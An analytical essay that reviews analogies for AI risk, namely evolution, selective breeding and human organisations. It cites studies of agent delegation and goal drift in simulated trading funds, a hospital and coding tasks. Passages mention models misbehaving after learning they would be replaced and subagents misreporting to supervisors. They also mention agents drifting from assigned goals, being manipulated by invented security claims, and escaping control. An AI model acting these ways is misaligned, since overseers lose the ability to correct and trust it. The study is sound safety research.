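The current statement of the case is Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", argues from evolution that training an AI towards a goal may not make the AI want that goal, because natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people happily use condoms.

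The book also uses evolution to argue that the results of training are hard to predict. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile response from the AI company Mechanize, summarises the argument as saying that nobody could easily have foreseen that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow huge colourful tails. It complains that the theory makes no testable predictions. Mechanize has an interest in the outcome, but its complaint is partly fair when applied to the claim about unpredictability. The claim that training can produce an objective other than the one it scores is easier to test, for example by changing the colour of the doors.

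Soares separated two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The modest claim is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value, and Swedish data on family size support it. The stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be very good. The modest claim can be true without the stronger one, because how bad the result would be depends on what else the AI valued and how much power it had.

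In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, the pessimist defends human evolution as a precedent because it is the only known case of an outer search producing a general intelligence. That makes it worth studying, but a single case can show only that an outcome is possible.

### Whether evolution selects for fitness at all

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals to betray, but concedes that the argument survives if evolution stands in for a *loss function*, the score that training is meant to reduce. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that it is technically wrong to say that evolution optimised humans for fitness, an objection that also applies to the loss-function version.

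For example, if a drought leaves only large, hard seeds, finches with deep beaks will raise more young. Selection then favours deep beaks, and fitness measures how strongly. In a wet year, selection might favour small beaks. Fitness is not itself a trait that the birds could acquire or fail to acquire. Sotala thinks the evolutionary record may even suggest that trained traits carry over to new settings fairly well.

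A reply to Sotala accepts most of his facts about evolution and agrees that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy, but still treats natural selection as a reasonable analogy. The reply seems right on the narrow point that selection kept whatever led to more descendants and still produced people who want other things, whatever we call fitness. Sotala's distinction is a stronger objection to claims about how badly people have failed, because measuring a failure requires a fixed target.

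Jacob Cannell argued the opposite in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He counted humans as an enormous success because there are so many copies of their genes. However, selection depends on how common a gene is relative to its rivals.

### Engineers in evolution's place

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argued that the analogy combines three assumptions: an automated search finds the AI's algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the algorithm it finds is intelligent without further learning from the search. He expected some of these to hold, but not all three.

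Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained system. This puts the engineers in the role of evolution. Byrnes pointed out that people invented aircraft by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding flying machines, and that people also designed every well-known learning algorithm. Automated search works well for complicated things that need little computation to run, such as programs that recognise trucks in photographs, but learning algorithms are usually simple and need a great deal of computation.

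Byrnes allowed for one possible exception, the language model GPT-3. Training had given it the ability to learn, in a sense, while reading a prompt, but he doubted that this was the right kind of learning for general intelligence. Language models have since become far more capable, which makes the exception harder to dismiss. Byrnes thought that giving an AI the right goals would be very difficult on either account, so he did not offer his comparison as reassurance.

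### What culture did for humans

Soares used the phrase *sharp left turn* for a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. The usual precedent is humanity's rapid rise after a long evolutionary history. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that this rise had a cause that AI development lacks.

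Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because its genes pass on almost none of it. Humans preserve more by teaching one another. Pope estimates that a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The figures are guesses and treat every update as equally useful, but even big errors would not close the gap.

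By contrast, AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, so there is no comparable store of wasted learning to release. To repeat evolution's failure, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimiser whose objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process.
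3. Let it run without supervision.

He compares learning from evolution to learning about car safety from a manufacturer that fitted landmines as hubcaps.

Pope also rejects the comparison between ancestral humans and a model in training. People alive today have learned in modern surroundings all their lives, not in the ancestral environment, so he regards them as a separate training run. This is a fair point about habits and beliefs, but it is weaker for the innate rewards that guide learning, such as the taste for sugar, because those developed in the ancestral environment and now operate in the modern one.

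Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard of proof would rule out most arguments from past cases, because it discards every precedent whose mechanism we understand and cannot find in AI. Pope's standard seems right for a prediction that depends entirely on one mechanism, but evolution could still illustrate a more general problem with several possible causes.

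Jan Kulveit wrote *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* because Pope's essay had won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and Kulveit thought part of it misled readers about evolutionary history. Pope certainly divides humans from other animals too sharply. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from older birds, so animals can pass on some learning without human language. Culture may therefore be only part of the explanation for what happened to humans.

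Since Pope wrote, developers have also begun rewarding models for solving problems through long chains of reasoning, so the inner process does more of the work. But training can still adjust a model according to what its reasoning contains, and unlike a newborn animal, the model doesn't start each problem from nothing. Today's methods are closer to meeting Pope's second condition, but they don't clearly meet all three.

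### Breeding as a closer comparison

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* answers Yudkowsky and Soares by arguing that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection. A breeder has a goal, examines each generation and chooses which animals will reproduce.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich develop a similar comparison with domestication, but they are arguing against a third use of evolution. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems would themselves undergo natural selection as companies competed, and that the survivors would be selfish and seek dominance. His argument uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and multiply better than others, and offspring inherit the differences.

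Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets all three conditions and has often produced meek, obedient animals. Which traits spread depends not on the conditions but on who selects, and so far people decide which AI systems to copy, change or abandon. Companies also borrow ideas from one another and replace whole designs, so AI systems don't descend in separate lines as animals mostly do.

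They do not equate "domesticated" with "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal. Breeders can also get the visible trait they selected for but damage other traits and regret it, as with flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. This is an example of pursuing a goal too literally rather than drifting from it.

An intelligent AI might realise which traits its breeders wanted and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection is circular, because an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish. But such a motive could come from something other than selection. Many AI safety researchers argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay in operation, an argument that Boudry and Friederich mention but leave aside.

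They accept Hendrycks's warning for AI systems that "go feral", or reproduce without human control. Even then, an intelligent system might plan its own successors, in which case its evolution would not be blind.

### What a planner can do that evolution cannot

Unlike a planner, natural selection has no representation of a goal and works only through consequences that actually happen. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky contrasts this with human brains, which can imagine how a trait would lead to reproduction. Nobody described natural selection until the nineteenth century, and early humans had no idea what genes were, so a drive to spread their genes would have been useless to them. Hunger, lust and affection for children promoted reproduction without requiring that knowledge.

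A planner can write its goal into the agent it builds, as the script in Veedrac's paperclip story does by putting the request into every query. It also has a reason to do so, because an agent with a different goal would usually produce a worse result by the planner's own criterion. This removes the main reason to expect such an agent to resemble humans in wanting the wrong thing.

Human evolution becomes relevant again if the plan is to train an agent instead of programming one. The planner is then like today's AI developers, who can state what they want but cannot write it directly into a network. Hubinger and colleagues' maze example is a better guide to that case than human evolution because it isolates the fault, which is that two objectives can earn the same score in training but later favour different actions.

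The second difference is that a planner can inspect an agent before it acts, by predicting what it will do, testing it or reading its code, whereas natural selection cannot examine a brain in advance. Taylor's rocket shows the limit of this advantage, since her planner can check that a design works but cannot find a better one. Predictions can also fail. A designer who knew everything about foragers' diets might have given them a taste for sugar without foreseeing soft drinks. And a planner that ranks plans by their results has reason to look only for faults that would spoil those results.

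Natural selection also cannot stop what it has produced, except when a line leaves too few descendants. A planner can do so by including a closing date or an off switch in the plan. If it falls idle after answering, it must include them in advance, and it will rank such a plan lower if the agent could have achieved more by continuing. The planner has a natural stopping point if someone asks for paperclips by tomorrow, but not if they ask for as many as possible.

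### What this leaves of the four claims

The claim about creation holds up best of the four. Natural selection produced organisms that plan, even though its criterion did not include brains or planning. That result doesn't depend on evolution's lack of foresight. A planner with foresight should find agents more easily, because it can go straight to a complete design, while evolution needed every intermediate form to survive. But foresight also gives a planner many alternatives to creating agents that evolution never had, such as placing an order online. The precedent therefore supports only the claim that a search for results can arrive at an agent, and doesn't show how often it would.

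Human evolution gives almost no reason to expect an agent built by an AI plan to persist. Humans exist today because lines that failed to reproduce died out, and an agent built for one task has not gone through that selection. Human evolution would become relevant if such agents began to reproduce and compete without anyone in control, the feral case that Boudry and Friederich describe.

Human evolution does not support the idea that an agent built by an AI plan would drift from its original goal, since spreading their genes was never people's own goal. The closest risk for such an agent is having the wrong goal from the start. This is plausible if the planner trains the agent, but much less so if the planner can specify the goal directly.

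Human history shows that a product can become far more capable than the process that made it, but it is a poor model of the harm that the subagent argument predicts, because of how a planner would treat Yudkowsky's fourth condition. A planner that wants a good result has a reason to pass on its goal, but not its safety properties. The limits that keep the planner harmless, such as having no memory, are not part of its goal, and an agent without them would probably get more done. Such an agent would follow its maker's goal more closely than humans ever followed natural selection's criterion, and the danger would come from whatever that goal left out.

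## What changes when the founder is an AI planner

Human organisations are a closer precedent than human evolution for an agent built by an AI's plan, because founders look ahead and choose an organisation as a means to a goal. But an AI planner would differ from a human founder in six ways: why it needs help, what the agent is made of, how faithfully the planner passes on its goal, how fast the agent acts, who can stop the agent, and whether the planner stays to correct it. Some of these differences make such an agent less worrying than the human cases suggest, and others make it more worrying.

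### Why a planner would want help

People set up organisations because they have too little time, and sometimes because they expect to die. An AI planner doesn't have to die, but it can run short of attention, because a language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a research system that gives most of the reading to subagents, which have their own context windows and send back short reports. The main agent does the reading itself only when a job is so small that delegating it would take more effort than it saved, much as Coase's founder hires only when hiring is cheaper than buying.

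The designers of that system told it to delegate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) counts how often AI agents delegate when the user neither asks for subagents nor forbids them. The tasks included deciding from 221 files whether a payments service was ready for release. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 delegated in 74 of its 100 runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 61, its Fable model in 44 and Claude Opus 5 in none. Every model's context window was big enough for the material, so lack of space can't fully explain the delegation. Sonnet 5 and Fable generally read more of the material when they delegated, but they chose when to do so, so it's hard to tell whether the subagents were the reason.

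Nobody has made a comparable count for human founders, so this is some of the most direct evidence for the creation claim. The evidence is limited, though, because a subagent that helps with one review is very different from an agent that runs independently for years. The gap between 74 and 0 also suggests that delegation depends heavily on how developers build and train a system. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests delegation by grading how well models create and brief helpers, and it counts vague assignments such as "check this" as failures.

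A human founder has to find, pay and manage staff, whereas a planner can start a subagent with a single command. If we judge by human organisations, we will therefore probably underestimate how readily a planner would create agents. We will also overestimate how long those agents need to last, since a planner that can keep running doesn't need agents that outlive it. A planner that shuts down after giving its answer does need one, to do any remaining work.

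### Copies in place of staff

Many of the classic explanations of drift start from the fact that people join an organisation with goals they already have. Michels's officials, for example, wanted to keep their salaries. Instead of recruiting people, an AI planner could write a program for the job or use copies of an existing AI system.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen argues that the best companies haven't taken over every industry because they can't copy themselves. Companies vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but evolution also requires replication. A division spun off from a large company may have none of what made its parent successful, because that depended on particular people working together. Improvements therefore don't build up from one generation of companies to the next as they do in bacteria. Branwen thinks the average company is little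 more efficient than it was 50 years ago, apart from gains due to new technology.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that a company staffed entirely by AI could overcome this limit. It could copy a brilliant engineer, or a whole team that works well together. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all the middle managers and review every product. Patel expects no principal-agent problem inside such a company, because every employee would work only for the company's success. By Coase's reasoning, such companies might become enormous, because they could organise work internally so cheaply. Patel gives this only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

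Patel expects the principal-agent problem between the company and its shareholders to get worse. The AI running the company would know everything that happened in it, while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. A person who asks a planner for something could end up in the shareholders' position. Someone reasoning from human organisations would therefore expect too much conflict between a planner and its helpers, and would underestimate how effectively the helpers could act together against the interests of everyone else.

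Copying also supplies the replication that Branwen says companies lack. If AI companies could reproduce and market competition determined which survived, those best at surviving and spreading would become more common. That would support the persistence claim in a way that human companies can't, but only if people let the copying continue.

### How a goal gets from one agent to the next

Software can copy an instruction exactly, but today's AI agents usually write a new one for each subagent. In *SearchSwarm*, a subagent's only information about the earlier work is what the main agent puts in its brief. If the brief leaves out too much, the subagent searches aimlessly or checks facts that the main agent has already confirmed. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal AI agents, says that a great deal depends on how well the main agent writes, because it explains the task in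 ordinary language that the subagent must interpret.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each handover lost 3% of the user's intent, a chain of five agents would lose about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. The 3% is illustrative, like the 10% per layer in Oliver Williamson's model of human hierarchies, and nobody has shown that it is realistic for AI. A planner could avoid some of the loss by attaching the original request to every brief, as the script in Veedrac's story does.

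Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economists' models of delegation apply to AI agents that supervise other AI agents. The supervisor usually can't see everything a subagent has read. It can't predict behaviour by inspecting the subagent's neural network, and it may not see the subagent's reasoning. A subagent could therefore misrepresent what it knows or has done. They suggest remedies from economics, including better tests before assigning work, closer monitoring and rewards based on results.

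Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that hidden information does no damage if the subagent reports truthfully and shares the supervisor's goals. As evidence that goals can diverge, they cite simulations in which models misbehaved after learning they were about to be replaced. Those simulations show that conflict is possible, but not how often it arises in ordinary work.

Even a perfect copy of a goal would include any mistake in the original. If someone asked for as many paperclips as possible and forgot to set a spending limit, a human buyer would probably check before spending all the company's money. If a thousand employees each independently had a 1% chance of objecting to an order, somebody would almost certainly object. A thousand copies of one AI system might all miss the same problem, so they could offer little more protection than a single copy. In this respect, the analogy with human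 organisations leads people to overestimate the risk that goals will drift and underestimate the risk that agents will pursue them too literally.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Identical copies can still drift if their experiences change how they behave. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each model had a standing instruction either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one of these goals, so the model had to choose between them.

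Arike and colleagues' main score is the share of its budget an agent invests in line with its goal when left alone, minus the share it invests that way when something interferes. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. They tested four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) with 20 random variations of each test.

In one test, agents were told either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, they received emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch. When the standing instruction only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit agents and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions agents. Drift nearly disappeared when the instruction added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one. This remedy is simple,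 but it works by telling the agent to disregard what the goal leaves out, and disregarding those things is what makes literal pursuit of a goal dangerous.

Another test resembled goal displacement. The agent had to make money first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. In general, the agents were worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones.

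To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the money-making phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift went away, so the length of the record was not the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift increased as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that the agents were imitating what they seemed to have been doing before, though most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, an agent can drift without a salary, a career or a wish to survive.

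### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a clearer instruction. All the newer models kept almost perfectly to the goal of making profits through 30 quarters of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash read its record and continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, where the older model's goal had also been changed, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others worked out the right goal and bought the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones.

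This resembles the moving-light experiments, in which newcomers learned a false judgement from existing members of the group. But a planner can remedy this in a way that a human organisation can't, by starting a fresh copy of the agent with the original instruction and no record of what happened before. The copy would also lack anything useful that the old agent had learned.

Menon and colleagues also simulated a hospital emergency department. They told the agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, then exposed them to patients' deaths and to messages arguing that the sickest should go first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept following the instruction. An agent that began to treat the sickest patients first would have counted as drifting, yet most people would prefer it in a real hospital. Some transcripts showed that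 models suspected a test, so they may have behaved differently than they would in a real hospital. Still, the experiment shows that a low drift score can be undesirable when the assigned goal is bad.

Drift in AI agents may also have a predictable direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests of three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The agents readily broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but were much less likely to give up security or privacy. They tended to break more rules as a task went on. Someone who could add comments to the code might get an agent to break a rule by inventing a security problem. So a copied model does bring something like prior goals to the job, the values it acquired in training, and every copy is likely to bring the same ones.

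These experiments used simple choices and obvious pressure, and Arike and colleagues warned that their test was already too easy for the best models. The experiments show that drift can happen without human staff and doesn't have to take decades, but they don't show that a capable agent will usually drift.

### Whether companies are already misaligned superintelligences

Some writers argue that people have already built powerful agents with the wrong goals, namely companies. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") describes a corporation as an AI that uses people as components and suggests that its goals may diverge from theirs. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), argued instead that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it ends up imagining "no-holds-barred capitalism".

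Others find the comparison reassuring. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations, together with their computers, already count as intelligent and have a lot of optimising power.

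Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that companies are superhuman only at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. But if Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of people from around the world in a 1999 game.

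AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, makes a similar argument using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A company comes closest to "collective" superintelligence, which combines many minds, but it doesn't think faster or better than a person. For example, ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

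Adding people brings diminishing returns on such problems. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a company always uses the best idea anyone has. On average, the best idea will score about 123 with 10 people, 138 with 100 and 149 with 1,000. Real companies would do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers don't always recognise the best idea.

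Yudkowsky also objects to using the comparison to dismiss concern about AI. If a superintelligence would have abilities that companies lack, the fact that people have survived companies is weak evidence that they would survive a superintelligence. This argument holds for his example, an AI that greatly outperforms humans and can improve its own design. But an agent built by a less capable planner might have few of those advantages, and a company could then be a reasonable guide to the agent's capabilities.

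### How much time people would have

Companies aren't fundamentally faster than their employees. An insurer with a thousand clerks can process a thousand claims at once, but it can't settle any one claim faster than a clerk can read it. Arbital lists faster thinking among the main differences between a company and a hypothetical AI that maximises paperclips, because such an AI could act before people or companies had time to react.

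The analogy with human organisations understates this risk because agents can work much faster. The March of Dimes spent years planning its new mission, and the Buck Trust case took months in court. An agent that finished its work overnight would leave no time for a similar debate. Agents could also drift from their goals in less time. The longest trading tests covered 74 quarters, more than 18 years of a human fund manager's career, in roughly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). But an agent that needed a factory built or goods delivered would still have to wait for them.

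### Courts, rivals and people who refuse

A company operates among governments, customers, suppliers and other companies of similar size, run by people about as clever as its own managers. Arbital points out that pressures from these groups often apply to managers personally. A chief executive who had a rival murdered might go to prison, while much of the benefit would go to shareholders. Yudkowsky adds that even a tobacco company is made up of people who might object to being turned into paperclips.

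The tobacco example also shows the limits of this protection. Employees have a strong reason to refuse when the harm would reach them, but tobacco companies found plenty of people willing to sell cigarettes to others. An AI agent might also refuse if training gave it suitable values, but its refusal could depend on how much it knows. In the *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) experiments, the subordinate agent sees only the instruction passed to it, and the first agent may have removed sensitive context from that instruction.

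Courts would find a plan-built agent harder to deal with than a company if it had copies on many computers and no clear owner. But a small agent running on its owner's server would be much easier to stop than a company, because it would have no property rights or employees to defend it, and the owner could switch it off without asking a judge. Comparing agents to human organisations therefore makes an agent seem harder to stop than it is if someone still controls it, and easier if it has escaped control or can outthink the people trying to stop it.

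### A founder who stays

Founders die, retire or get dismissed, and much of the drift in human organisations happens after they have gone. A planner that keeps running could supervise its agents indefinitely. Patel imagines a central AI that repeatedly sends out copies of itself and then absorbs what they have learned, which would give it far more control than any human founder has had. If we judged a planner like this by the human cases, we would overestimate the risk of drift.

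Even a planner that stays may see little of what its agents do. In *SearchSwarm*, the main agent can't watch a subagent at work and only receives its report. An agent may also not follow a correction. In another of their trading tests, Menon and colleagues changed the standing instruction from making profits to cutting emissions after 15 quarters. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. Nobody announced the change, so these models may not have noticed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when it could reason before acting.

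If the planner goes idle after producing its plan, the agent is like an endowed foundation whose founder dies on the first day. The agent might have even less oversight, because a foundation at least has trustees and an attorney general. In that case the human precedent understates the risk, unless the person who asked for the plan supervises the agent.

A planner that stays to supervise its agents would also correct them only towards the goal it was given. If that goal is wrong, close supervision makes the agents better at pursuing it. A person who can see the plan and change the goal would help.

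### Drexler's use of organisations as a model

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler treats organisations as a guide to using powerful AI safely. He argues that much thinking about AI risk assumes a single agent that makes plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out. But large human projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, usually have separate planners, managers, workers and auditors, and merging these roles would make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

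Drexler proposes arranging AI systems in a similar way:

1. People describe a goal to several different AI models, which each suggest plans.
2. Other models compare and criticise the plans, and people use this advice to choose one.
3. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a limited task, a budget and a deadline.
4. Independent systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan.

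The models can have any level of capability, because the safety comes from how the roles fit together. This addresses the subagent argument, since a plan that included an agent with no limits would have to get past the critics before anyone carried it out. Drexler also thinks people should usually reject poorly explained plans. The user in Veedrac's story applied a basic version of this check by reading the script and not running it.

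One reader thought that human decisions would make such a system too slow to compete with a hostile AI, and that agents which were each well behaved could still push the whole system off course by competing for larger budgets. Another replied that AI models could do most of the checking, so the system could work quickly, though it might need 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware. This would give up some of the human control that made the proposal attractive.

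*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also borrows from human organisations. Its framework for delegation between people and AI agents covers who has authority, who is accountable and where each role ends. It says existing methods rely on simple rules and can't reliably handle unexpected failures.

Drexler's design depends on the critics being independent of the planner. Human auditors can fail too, but they usually have different training and experience from the people they audit. If the planner and its critics are copies of one model, they may overlook the same fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that at least one agent in any chain check its work against an independent source. That would catch many factual errors. An omission from the original goal is harder to catch, because the person who made the request may be the only independent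 source for what they wanted.
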